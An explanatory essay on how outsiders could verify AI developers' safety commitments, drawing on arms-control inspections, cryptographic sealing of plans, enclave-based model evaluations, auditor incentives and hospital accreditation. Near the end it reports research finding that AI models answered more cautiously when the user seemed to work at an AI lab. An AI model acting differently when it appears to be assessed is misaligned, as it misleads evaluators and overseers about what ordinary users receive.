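Under the scoring rule for moved goals, the extensions count as revisions and the 2012 deadline as missed, regardless of what the members agreed beforehand. But inspectors watched the destruction and counted what was left, so everyone knew roughly how far behind each country was. Outsiders can't measure progress this way when a developer is 45% of the way through a safety project, because there is no comparable stockpile to count.

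The OPCW does not always name the countries whose disarmament it reports. One government asked for anonymity, so official reports call it "a State Party", although it is widely believed to be South Korea. The public still knows that this country destroyed its declared chemical weapons in 2008.

### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

A chemical plant may have trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons, and a military base certainly has secrets. The convention deals with this through managed access, which means that the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors can see. The host may:

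- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- agree with the inspectors on where they may go inside a site
- limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled substances are present
- let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them

If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. It might cover a machine, for example, but let them measure the pipes that lead into it. (Physicists have also designed ways to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design.)

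Random selection is good at catching widespread cheating but poor at finding a single hidden room. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors choose five. If one building contains banned work, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If four do, the chance of picking at least one is about 72%. If the inspectors choose on the day, the host also can't know in advance which buildings to clean up.

These measures help only at sites the inspectors know about, so the convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

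No state has ever used this power. If a government asked for an inspection and the inspectors found nothing, it would be embarrassed, might have exposed its intelligence sources and could expect a challenge in return. The host can also keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive, though the inspectors can monitor vehicles that leave during that time. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to know how much because no such inspection has taken place.

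### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of everything Syria had declared. A tracker that checked only this milestone would have recorded it as met.

In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had either kept some of its weapons or made new ones.

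The OPCW already had doubts about Syria's declaration and had set up a team in 2014 to examine it. The government went on to amend the declaration many times. Samples the team took in some places contained traces of chemicals that the declaration didn't explain. By 2025 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. After Assad's fall the new authorities invited inspectors back, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to chemical weapons, far more than Assad's government had declared.

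The OPCW could therefore tell that the declaration was incomplete years before it could identify what was missing. Its running count of open issues was probably more informative than a verdict would have been.

### What an AI tracker can borrow

Some of these methods need no treaty. A tracker can use graded wording, so that it never reports "the tests the developer showed us followed its framework" as "the developer followed its framework". It can wait until the developer has finalized the list of test records before choosing which ones to examine, and it can let the developer redact dangerous details.

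The inspectors' other advantages are much harder to copy. The IAEA has legal rights of access, while a developer that invites a tracker in can usually withdraw the invitation, although the Illinois auditors will be an exception. The IAEA also receives intelligence from governments. In 2008, for example, the United States gave it detailed information about the Syrian reactor. An AI tracker has no satellites or spies, so it would have to rely on employees, cloud providers and journalists to learn about something a developer had not declared.

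Nuclear inspectors can also count and weigh nuclear material. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because training a large model takes a great many specialised chips. An inspector could add up the hours a developer's chips were available, subtract the hours spent on declared uses and ask about the rest.

How well this would work depends on the developer's size. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 8% of its yearly total, for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A gap that large would be hard to miss. With 500,000 such chips, a company could do the same run with 1.6% of its total, and the gap might pass for idle time or bad record-keeping. Inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

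Chip accounts would also do little to show whether a developer followed its safety framework. They might expose a secret training run, but a developer that skips a safety test uses less computing power. Copies of a model's weights also have no physical mass that inspectors could measure.

Researchers who study international AI agreements mostly want to verify limits on training or deployment, so they are more hopeful about using chips for verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private information.

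Later papers disagree about how much of the technology is ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative technical advances. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

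Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest, proposing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training, track AI chips and ban some research. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will is missing and that new methods of building AI could weaken it.

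The disagreement is partly about what states would check. Inspectors can find and count chips in large data centres more easily than they can learn, without seeing anyone's secrets, what the chips are computing. Checking a safety framework is harder still in one respect, because the inspector also needs to know what people at the company tested, concluded and decided. Whistleblowers could help with that, and are the only part of these proposals that a tracker could use without new hardware or a treaty.

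## Plans sealed in advance and opened later

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has rewritten the hidden passages of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the company could fix this without revealing them. On the day it finished the full text, it could publish a short string of characters calculated from that text. If it later released the hidden passages or showed them to a monitor, anyone able to read them could use the string to check whether they had changed.

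### How a hash seals a plan

The string comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

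A hash of the plan alone wouldn't keep a short plan secret. Suppose the plan is "Finish the security review by" followed by a date next year. A rival who guesses the wording can hash the sentence with each of the 365 dates and see which result matches the published hash. Even if the rival also has to consider 1,000 possible tasks, there are only 365,000 sentences, which a laptop can try in about a second.

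The developer therefore picks a long random value, r, keeps it secret, and hashes it together with the plan:

c = H(plan, r)

H is the hash function, and c is the string that the developer publishes. If r consists of 256 random bits, it has about 10^77 possible values, so guessing is hopeless even for someone who knows the wording. To open the plan, the developer publishes both the plan and r. Anyone can then calculate H(plan, r) and compare the result with c. (Cryptographers call c a commitment, but "seal" is clearer where a commitment also means a promise.)

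A good seal is *hiding*, which means that nobody can learn the plan from c before the developer opens it. It is also *binding*, which means that the developer can't find a different plan and random value that give the same c, and so can't switch plans after sealing one.

The seal gets its date from where the developer publishes it. A developer could edit its own website, so it should use a register that somebody else runs. A seal registered on January 4 shows that the plan existed by then, but not that the work still lay ahead, because the developer could have finished it in December.

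### Ten sealed milestones

Suppose a developer has ten milestones for the year. It writes each one in its own file, with the exact wording, due date and test of completion, and picks a separate random value for each. On January 4 it publishes the ten seals, c₁ to c₁₀, with the milestones' due dates.

On June 30, when milestone 3 is due, the developer publishes r₃ and the text: "By June 30, outside experts will have spent 200 hours trying to get our newest model to help with biological weapons, and we will have a written report of what they found." A tracker hashes the two together and gets c₃, so the developer must have written this sentence by January 4 and can't have softened it since. The seven milestones due later in the year remain secret. If the developer had used one random value for all ten, opening the first would have let rivals guess the others.

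If the developer decides in May that it needs until September, it can register a new seal that replaces the third, say so publicly, and still open the original on June 30. A tracker can then record the milestone as revised.

If the developer opens nothing on June 30, everyone can see that it has broken its promise to open the seal. If it did the work but wants to keep the details secret, it can still show the text and r₃ to a confidential monitor, who checks them against the public seal. The seal prevents the developer from showing the monitor an easier plan than the one it registered.

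Nobody can open a seal without r, so if a developer loses r, or claims to have lost it, the plan can stay secret for good. The developer can prevent this by leaving the plan and r with a notary, who will open the seal on the due date even if the developer no longer wants that. But the notary could then read the plan.

### Opening one item from a long list

Ten seals fit easily on a page, but a developer might want to seal 10,000 test records. With a hash tree it needs to publish only one string, the root. For the ten milestones, it hashes the seals in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left:

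- A = H(c₁, c₂), B = H(c₃, c₄), C = H(c₅, c₆), D = H(c₇, c₈), E = H(c₉, c₁₀)
- F = H(A, B), G = H(C, D)
- K = H(F, G)
- root = H(K, E)

To open milestone 3 alone, the developer publishes its text and r₃, together with c₄, A, G and E. A reader calculates c₃, then B, F, K and the root, and checks that the root matches the published one. The four extra strings reveal nothing useful about the other milestones, because each of those milestones has its own random value. A list of 1,000 items would require 10 extra strings, and a list of a million would require only 20.

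This makes random checks practical. A developer could put every safety-test record from the past three months into one tree and publish the root. A tracker could then choose 30 records at random, and the developer would open only those. The developer couldn't write a missing record after learning which ones the tracker wanted.

### Sealing several plans and opening the convenient one

A developer could seal several conflicting plans and later open only the one that matched what happened. For example, it could seal one plan to finish a project in March, another to finish it in June and a third to abandon it. It would then appear to have kept to its plan, and every seal would be genuine. A hash tree makes this even easier because its root looks the same whether it covers ten plans or ten thousand.

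The remedy is a single register and a published count. The developer states in January that it has ten milestones, numbered 1 to 10, and promises to open every one. Trackers ignore any seal published elsewhere. If milestones 3 and 4 contradict each other, readers will eventually see both. With a hash tree, the developer publishes the count beside the root, and the way the extra strings fit together shows an opened item's position in the list.

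The register must also show everyone the same entries. An operator who wanted to help a developer could delete an awkward seal or show different lists to different readers, so several outsiders should keep copies. The operator can make these easy to compare by publishing a new root hash for the whole register every day.

A register doesn't stop a developer from sealing vague or trivial milestones, and nobody can object to wording they can't see. A tracker could ask the developer to open two of the ten milestones immediately, chosen at random. If five of the ten were vague, the tracker would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of those five, but two milestones would become public early. A confidential monitor could instead read all ten before the developer seals them and publish how many have a clear test of completion.

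### What happened to registered plans in medicine

Medical researchers register their plans mainly to stop themselves and each other from choosing a flattering result afterwards. Trials measure outcomes, such as deaths within a year, to judge a treatment. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Trial registers therefore require researchers to publish a dated list of their outcomes at the start.

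Researchers who fear that a rival will take their idea can use embargoed preregistration. They deposit the plan with a repository such as the Open Science Framework, which dates it, freezes it and keeps it private until the embargo ends. The repository holds the plan as a notary would hold a sealed envelope. The researchers have to trust the repository with their plan, but readers don't have to rely on the researchers to reveal it.

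In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether published trials had followed their plans, whereas trial trackers look for overdue results. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the article with those planned in the pre-trial protocol or, if they couldn't find one, in the last pre-trial registry entry. They accepted any change that the article declared.

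The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of the 818 secondary ones (55%). They also included 365 new outcomes without saying so. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that required a correction. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles breached.

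The sample covers six weeks at five journals, and the team didn't try to judge whether any particular switch misled doctors. But the plans had dates, and the journals' editors could have made the same comparison before publication. Registration made the changes detectable but didn't prevent them. Detecting them took between one and seven hours per trial, so anyone who sets up a register for AI milestones should pay people to read what it releases.

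### Proofs about a hidden computation

Opening a seal reveals the plan. Two other methods can show that something is true of a file that stays hidden.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true, and reveals nothing else about the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for testing language models:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable scores.
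2. The developer seals the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and produces a proof of its score.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Because the developer seals the weights before it sees the texts, it can't adjust the model to do well on them.

Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results, rather than timing complete proofs. The estimates also assume a text of only 512 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the leading models are far larger than these.

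Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Proving that a developer followed a promised training method from start to finish is therefore impractical for now.

The second method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the hardware. When the enclave starts, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key. An outsider checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches software they have already inspected before sending any data. This process, called attestation, shows which program is running. If the program also hashes its inputs and results, the enclave can certify that a particular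 model got a particular score on a particular test.

An enclave can handle larger models than today's zero-knowledge proofs can, but its users have to trust the manufacturer and trust that it isn't colluding with the company that runs the computer.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, in an Amazon enclave. They gave it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their design ties each result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes that record in a public log. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Much of the difference arose because this kind of enclave couldn't use graphics chips, and the researchers expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost greatly.

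On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial on newer hardware, which it called the first double-blind evaluation of a company's private, advanced model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights of Google's Gemini Flash Lite model, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

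*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial of the procedure. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute used it to evaluate GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of public data. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for moving the data and computing. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software for both trials, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the first trial missed the main goal because neither side had anything confidential to protect.

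In the 2026 trial, AVERI still had to place a good deal of trust in Google, whose model it was testing. Under the full procedure, each side inspects the other's code, or at least confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Even so, the trial was safer than sending the questions through Google's ordinary service, where Google would have received them in readable form.

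A proof about one set of weights doesn't show that customers get the same model, since a developer could let an auditor test a cautious model and then release a different one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in an enclave too. Anthropic's prototype for tracing outputs to a specific model has a similar purpose. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses it under the name "provable inference".

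Zero-knowledge proofs also require an exactly specified test, while many milestones require a reader's judgement. A hash can't show whether security reviewers took insider threats seriously. A LessWrong proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would replace the human intermediary with a trusted language model in a trusted computing environment. The model could read a confidential review and release only a verdict. This suits secret plans well, but a developer could write its documents to mislead the model, and outsiders couldn't check for this because they couldn't read the documents.

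### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors may one day have to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how its owner built it. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed how they could do this.

Neutrons pass through the object into a set of detectors, which form bubbles when hit. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, so the host first exposes the detectors, in private, to the opposite pattern. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 500 bubbles in one detector and 900 in another. The host preloads the first with 700 and the second with 300. If the warhead is genuine, both will end up with about 1,200, the same number as if no object had been there. The inspector learns that the object matches but nothing about its shape. A fake with a different design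 would leave an uneven pattern.

A dishonest host might preload the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. Suppose a host presents nine fakes alongside the reference and preloads nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The reference has a 10% chance of getting the right set, in which case the test finds no mismatch. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19% of the time. Repeating the test makes escape less likely.

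In the experiment, Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They could confirm a matching arrangement and recognise significantly different ones, though they tested from only one angle and at one neutron energy. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a related method that uses lower-energy neutrons, which its inventors had tried only in computer simulations.

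Both methods require a reference object that everyone accepts as genuine. AI models are simple to compare, because two files with the same hash are the same model. But there is no reference copy of a good security review to compare a new one with.

### Milestones that leave a digital trace

A seal can't show that the developer did the planned work, did it well, or was right to plan it. For some milestones, a digital trace can show that part of the work took place.

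| Milestone | Possible trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Enclave's signed record of the model, test and score | The test ran and gave this score | Whether the test was good enough to find the danger |
| Write an internal report | Dated seal of the finished report | The file existed by the deadline | Whether the report is any good |
| Screen users' requests with a safety program | Attestation from the computers that run the service | The program was running on those computers | How much misuse it catches, and whether other computers run without it |
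| Keep records of AI development | Daily root of a hash tree | Nobody altered the records later | Whether the records are complete |
| Install physical security or train staff | Door logs or attendance lists | Very little, because the developer controls them | Nearly everything |

Anthropic could have sealed its data retention report on the day the company finished it. The public would then have known that a file existed before the deadline, though the file could have been blank. An evaluator who later read the report in confidence could have checked it against the seal and confirmed that it was the original and was finished on time.

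A trace is much stronger evidence if the developer seals it when the work happens. A developer that skipped a test in March could invent a result in June, when a tracker asks to see it. If the developer had to register a seal of its test records every evening, it would have to invent the result in March, before knowing whether anyone would ask.

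## How much a verdict tells the public, and how much it gives away

A developer that seals its test records every evening can still seal an invented result, and a tracker may not notice. Trackers also sometimes give a failing verdict to a developer that did what it promised. The value of a published verdict as evidence therefore depends on how often the tracker makes each of these errors.

### What a pass is worth

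Suppose developers keep 80 of every 100 commitments, and a tracker correctly passes 95% of the kept ones. A light check catches 30% of breaches and a thorough one catches 90%.

| Of 100 commitments | Light check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and passed | 76 | 76 |
| Kept but failed | 4 | 4 |
| Broken but passed | 14 | 2 |
| Broken and failed | 6 | 18 |
| Chance that a passed commitment was kept | 76 of 90 = 84% | 76 of 78 = 97% |
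| Chance that a failed commitment was broken | 6 of 10 = 60% | 18 of 22 = 82% |

Without the check, someone would already be 80% confident that the developer had kept a given commitment. A pass from the light check raises that to only 84%. A fail has a much larger effect, raising the chance of a breach from 20% to 60%. But four in ten fails are wrong, so a tracker that can only check lightly should treat a fail as a reason to ask for more evidence before it accuses anyone. Even a developer that kept all ten of its commitments would have a 40% chance of getting at least one undeserved fail.

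A light check also overstates how well the developer kept its commitments. If it kept eight out of ten, the light check would pass nine on average and the thorough check about 7.8. Readers comparing two developers with different trackers might prefer the one whose tracker checked less thoroughly.

A tracker with little access can make its passes more reliable by giving fewer of them. Suppose it passes a commitment only when it has seen good evidence, and so passes 40 of the 80 kept commitments and, by mistake, 2 of the 20 broken ones. There is then a 95% chance that a commitment it passes was kept. If the tracker fails the same ten commitments as before, it has to report "could not be determined" for the other 48.

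A detection rate of 30% may not be too pessimistic, because a private inspector of American hospitals has done worse. Hospitals that want to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can pay a private accreditor to inspect them. In 2004 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported on 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest of these accreditors. State inspectors found that 157 fell short of Medicare's requirements, and the Joint Commission had missed 78% of those 157. If the state inspectors were right, a clean inspection by the Joint Commission raised the chance that a hospital met the requirements from 69% to at most 74%.

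### What rivals and thieves can learn

Developers worry that verdicts will reveal their plans. How much verdicts reveal can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten separate verdicts can form 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of pass and fail, so they carry at most 10 bits. A count of passes has only 11 possible values, from 0 to 10, so it carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. If rivals already give each milestone an 80% chance of passing, they learn only about 7.2 bits from the ten verdicts and 2.3 from the count.

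A milestone's title and date can reveal far more than the verdict, which adds at most one bit. If a rival can think of 1,000 plausible tasks and 365 possible dates, learning the right combination for one milestone gives the rival about 18.5 bits.

Bits measure how much outsiders learn but not how much harm they could do with it. A verdict that a developer missed its milestone to close the remote connection to the weight servers would help a thief a great deal. A count can also expose a single verdict to someone who knows the rest. If public evidence shows that a developer completed nine milestones, a rival can infer from a count of nine out of ten that the developer missed the tenth.

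Suppose a developer has four milestones on security, three on testing and three on staff and governance. A tracker could publish the results in several ways:

| What the tracker publishes | Most that it reveals | What the public can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every title, date and verdict | The plan itself | Nothing is missing |
| Ten numbered verdicts without titles | 10 bits | Whether the missed milestones mattered |
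| Number of passes in each category | 6.3 bits | Which milestone in a category the developer missed |
| Total number of passes | 3.5 bits | Whether it missed security work or paperwork |
| Every title, date and verdict, six months late | An old plan | The result, while it is still news |

The total is the safest to publish and the least useful. A developer that failed only to protect its model weights gets nine out of ten, and so does one that failed only to finish a training course. Category counts separate the two, although they also tell thieves that one of the security measures is behind schedule. (A category with only one milestone offers no protection at all.)

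Delaying a verdict works well for a security flaw that the developer expects to fix soon, but badly for a promise to test a model before release, because customers may have used the model for months before they learn that the developer skipped the test. The tracker should set the length of the delay in advance, or the developer will be tempted to ask for more time whenever the result is bad.

For most developers, it is probably best to publish category counts immediately and the titles and verdicts after a fixed delay. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold titles but rarely a good reason to withhold counts, because counts reveal so little to rivals.

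### Who chooses and pays the checker

A tracker's detection rate depends on both what it finds and what it is willing to report. An auditor that finds 90% of breaches but reports only a third of those has the same 30% rate as one that hardly looked, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

An auditor has a reason to keep quiet if the company it audits can replace it. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year may be lenient. The companies that signed the White House Accord also hire their own auditors.

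The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

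This system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

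The trial included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
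- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. For particles in the air, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

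Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, these figures imply that they caught about 35% of breaches under the old system and 86% under the new one, close to the rates for the light and thorough checks in the invented example. A pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66% under the old system, and from 62% to 92% under the new one.

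About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. The plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

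More honest auditing raised the share of readings within the legal limit by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they also had the most to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when a plant was less than 50% over. More honest verdicts apparently changed behaviour mainly where someone was ready to punish the violations they revealed.

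The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, since the plants in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

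AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigned their auditors, and a second team could repeat one verdict in five. But a second sample from the same pipe is a much cleaner test of an auditor than a second opinion on whether a safety review was thorough. The second team would also have to see the developer's secrets. And Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can audit a leading AI developer, so a random draw might often produce the same name. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, believes that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

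Money isn't the only source of leniency. Embedded assessors get a desk at the company and may come to see its staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so the trial offers little evidence on this. Frequent rotation would limit such friendships, but each new assessor would need time to learn how the company works. (Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors face that problem.)

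### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a scheme with almost no outside check. Public trust in the industry had fallen after several disasters, above all the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the scheme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress once a year. No outsider had to verify the grades, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

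King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used mandatory federal reports on toxic emissions, weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared each facility with others of similar size in its sector. Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members.

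A stricter statistical test, which controls for lasting differences between firms, showed no significant effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, but more confident that it didn't speed up its members' progress. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have advertised a dramatic improvement even though its members were not leading it.

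The results fit King and Lenox's worry about a "smoke screen". When good and bad companies all display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, so poor performers gain from joining. Every company that signs the White House Accord gets the same credit for signing, whatever it does next.

Members in the study might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully, and the data cover routine emissions but not accidents or worker safety. The study also can't show that outside checks would have solved the problem, since nearly all members went without them. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme like this needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and they cite the nuclear operators' institute, which had a regulator's backing. Basta reports in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing.

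### Accredited hospitals

Hospital accreditors send inspectors, but it is unclear how much a patient can learn from their approval. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead, using data from more than 4 million hospital stays by Medicare patients.

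| | Private accreditation | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

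The study compares hospitals inspected by two kinds of checker, so it doesn't show that inspection is useless. The state-inspected hospitals were much smaller and more rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for this but couldn't rule out other differences.

Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objected that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, who mostly examine a hospital's staff, equipment and procedures. But a patient who sees an accreditation certificate probably hopes it means a better chance of survival. Readers of an AI tracker's verdicts could likewise assume that if a company kept its safety commitments, those commitments were adequate.

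Other research is more favourable. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 15 studies that reported positive effects on patients' outcomes and 5 that found none. Several of the positive studies found lower death rates in hospitals that met most of an accreditor's standards than in hospitals that met fewer. Patients may therefore learn more from a graded result than from a bare pass, although better hospitals may simply find it easier to meet the standards.

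### How developers could game a tracker

Once a verdict affects a developer's reputation, the developer has a reason to earn a good one with as little effort as possible. The simplest way is to promise only what it is sure to do. Responsible Care's pollution code required the "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. If a developer is 99% certain to keep a commitment, readers learn almost nothing from a pass, even if the tracker is never wrong.

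Outside experts could rate the difficulty of each milestone before the work starts, and the tracker could publish the ratings beside the count. The experts would need to see the plans, and developers would dispute their ratings. Difficulty is also a poor guide to importance. For example, promptly cancelling former employees' passwords is easy but important.

A developer could also withdraw two of its ten milestones just before they fall due and complete the rest. The tracker should keep those two in the total and mark them as revised, or it will report eight out of eight. The count won't show whether the developer had a good reason to drop them.

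The hardest kind of gaming to notice is moving effort towards whatever the tracker checks. A developer might take engineers off an unlisted safety project to finish a listed one on time, which would improve its score but might make its models less safe.

Hospitals seem to respond to being watched. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, by Barnett and colleagues, examined 1,984 American hospitals in the weeks around a surprise visit from the Joint Commission. According to a summary by Lam and colleagues, death rates fell in the week of the visit and then returned to normal. In Gujarat, auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters properly only for the day of the visit.

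AI models can add to this problem even if the developer doesn't intend it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Tests by a known assessor may therefore be slightly misleading about what ordinary users get.

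A tracker can reduce this kind of gaming by choosing what to check after the work is due. Suppose a developer has 50 safety tasks, neglects five of them, and has to show the tracker ten chosen at random. The ten have a 69% chance of including at least one neglected task, but the tracker also has to recognise the neglect. The light check, with its 30% detection rate, has a 27% chance of catching the developer, compared with 64% for the thorough check.

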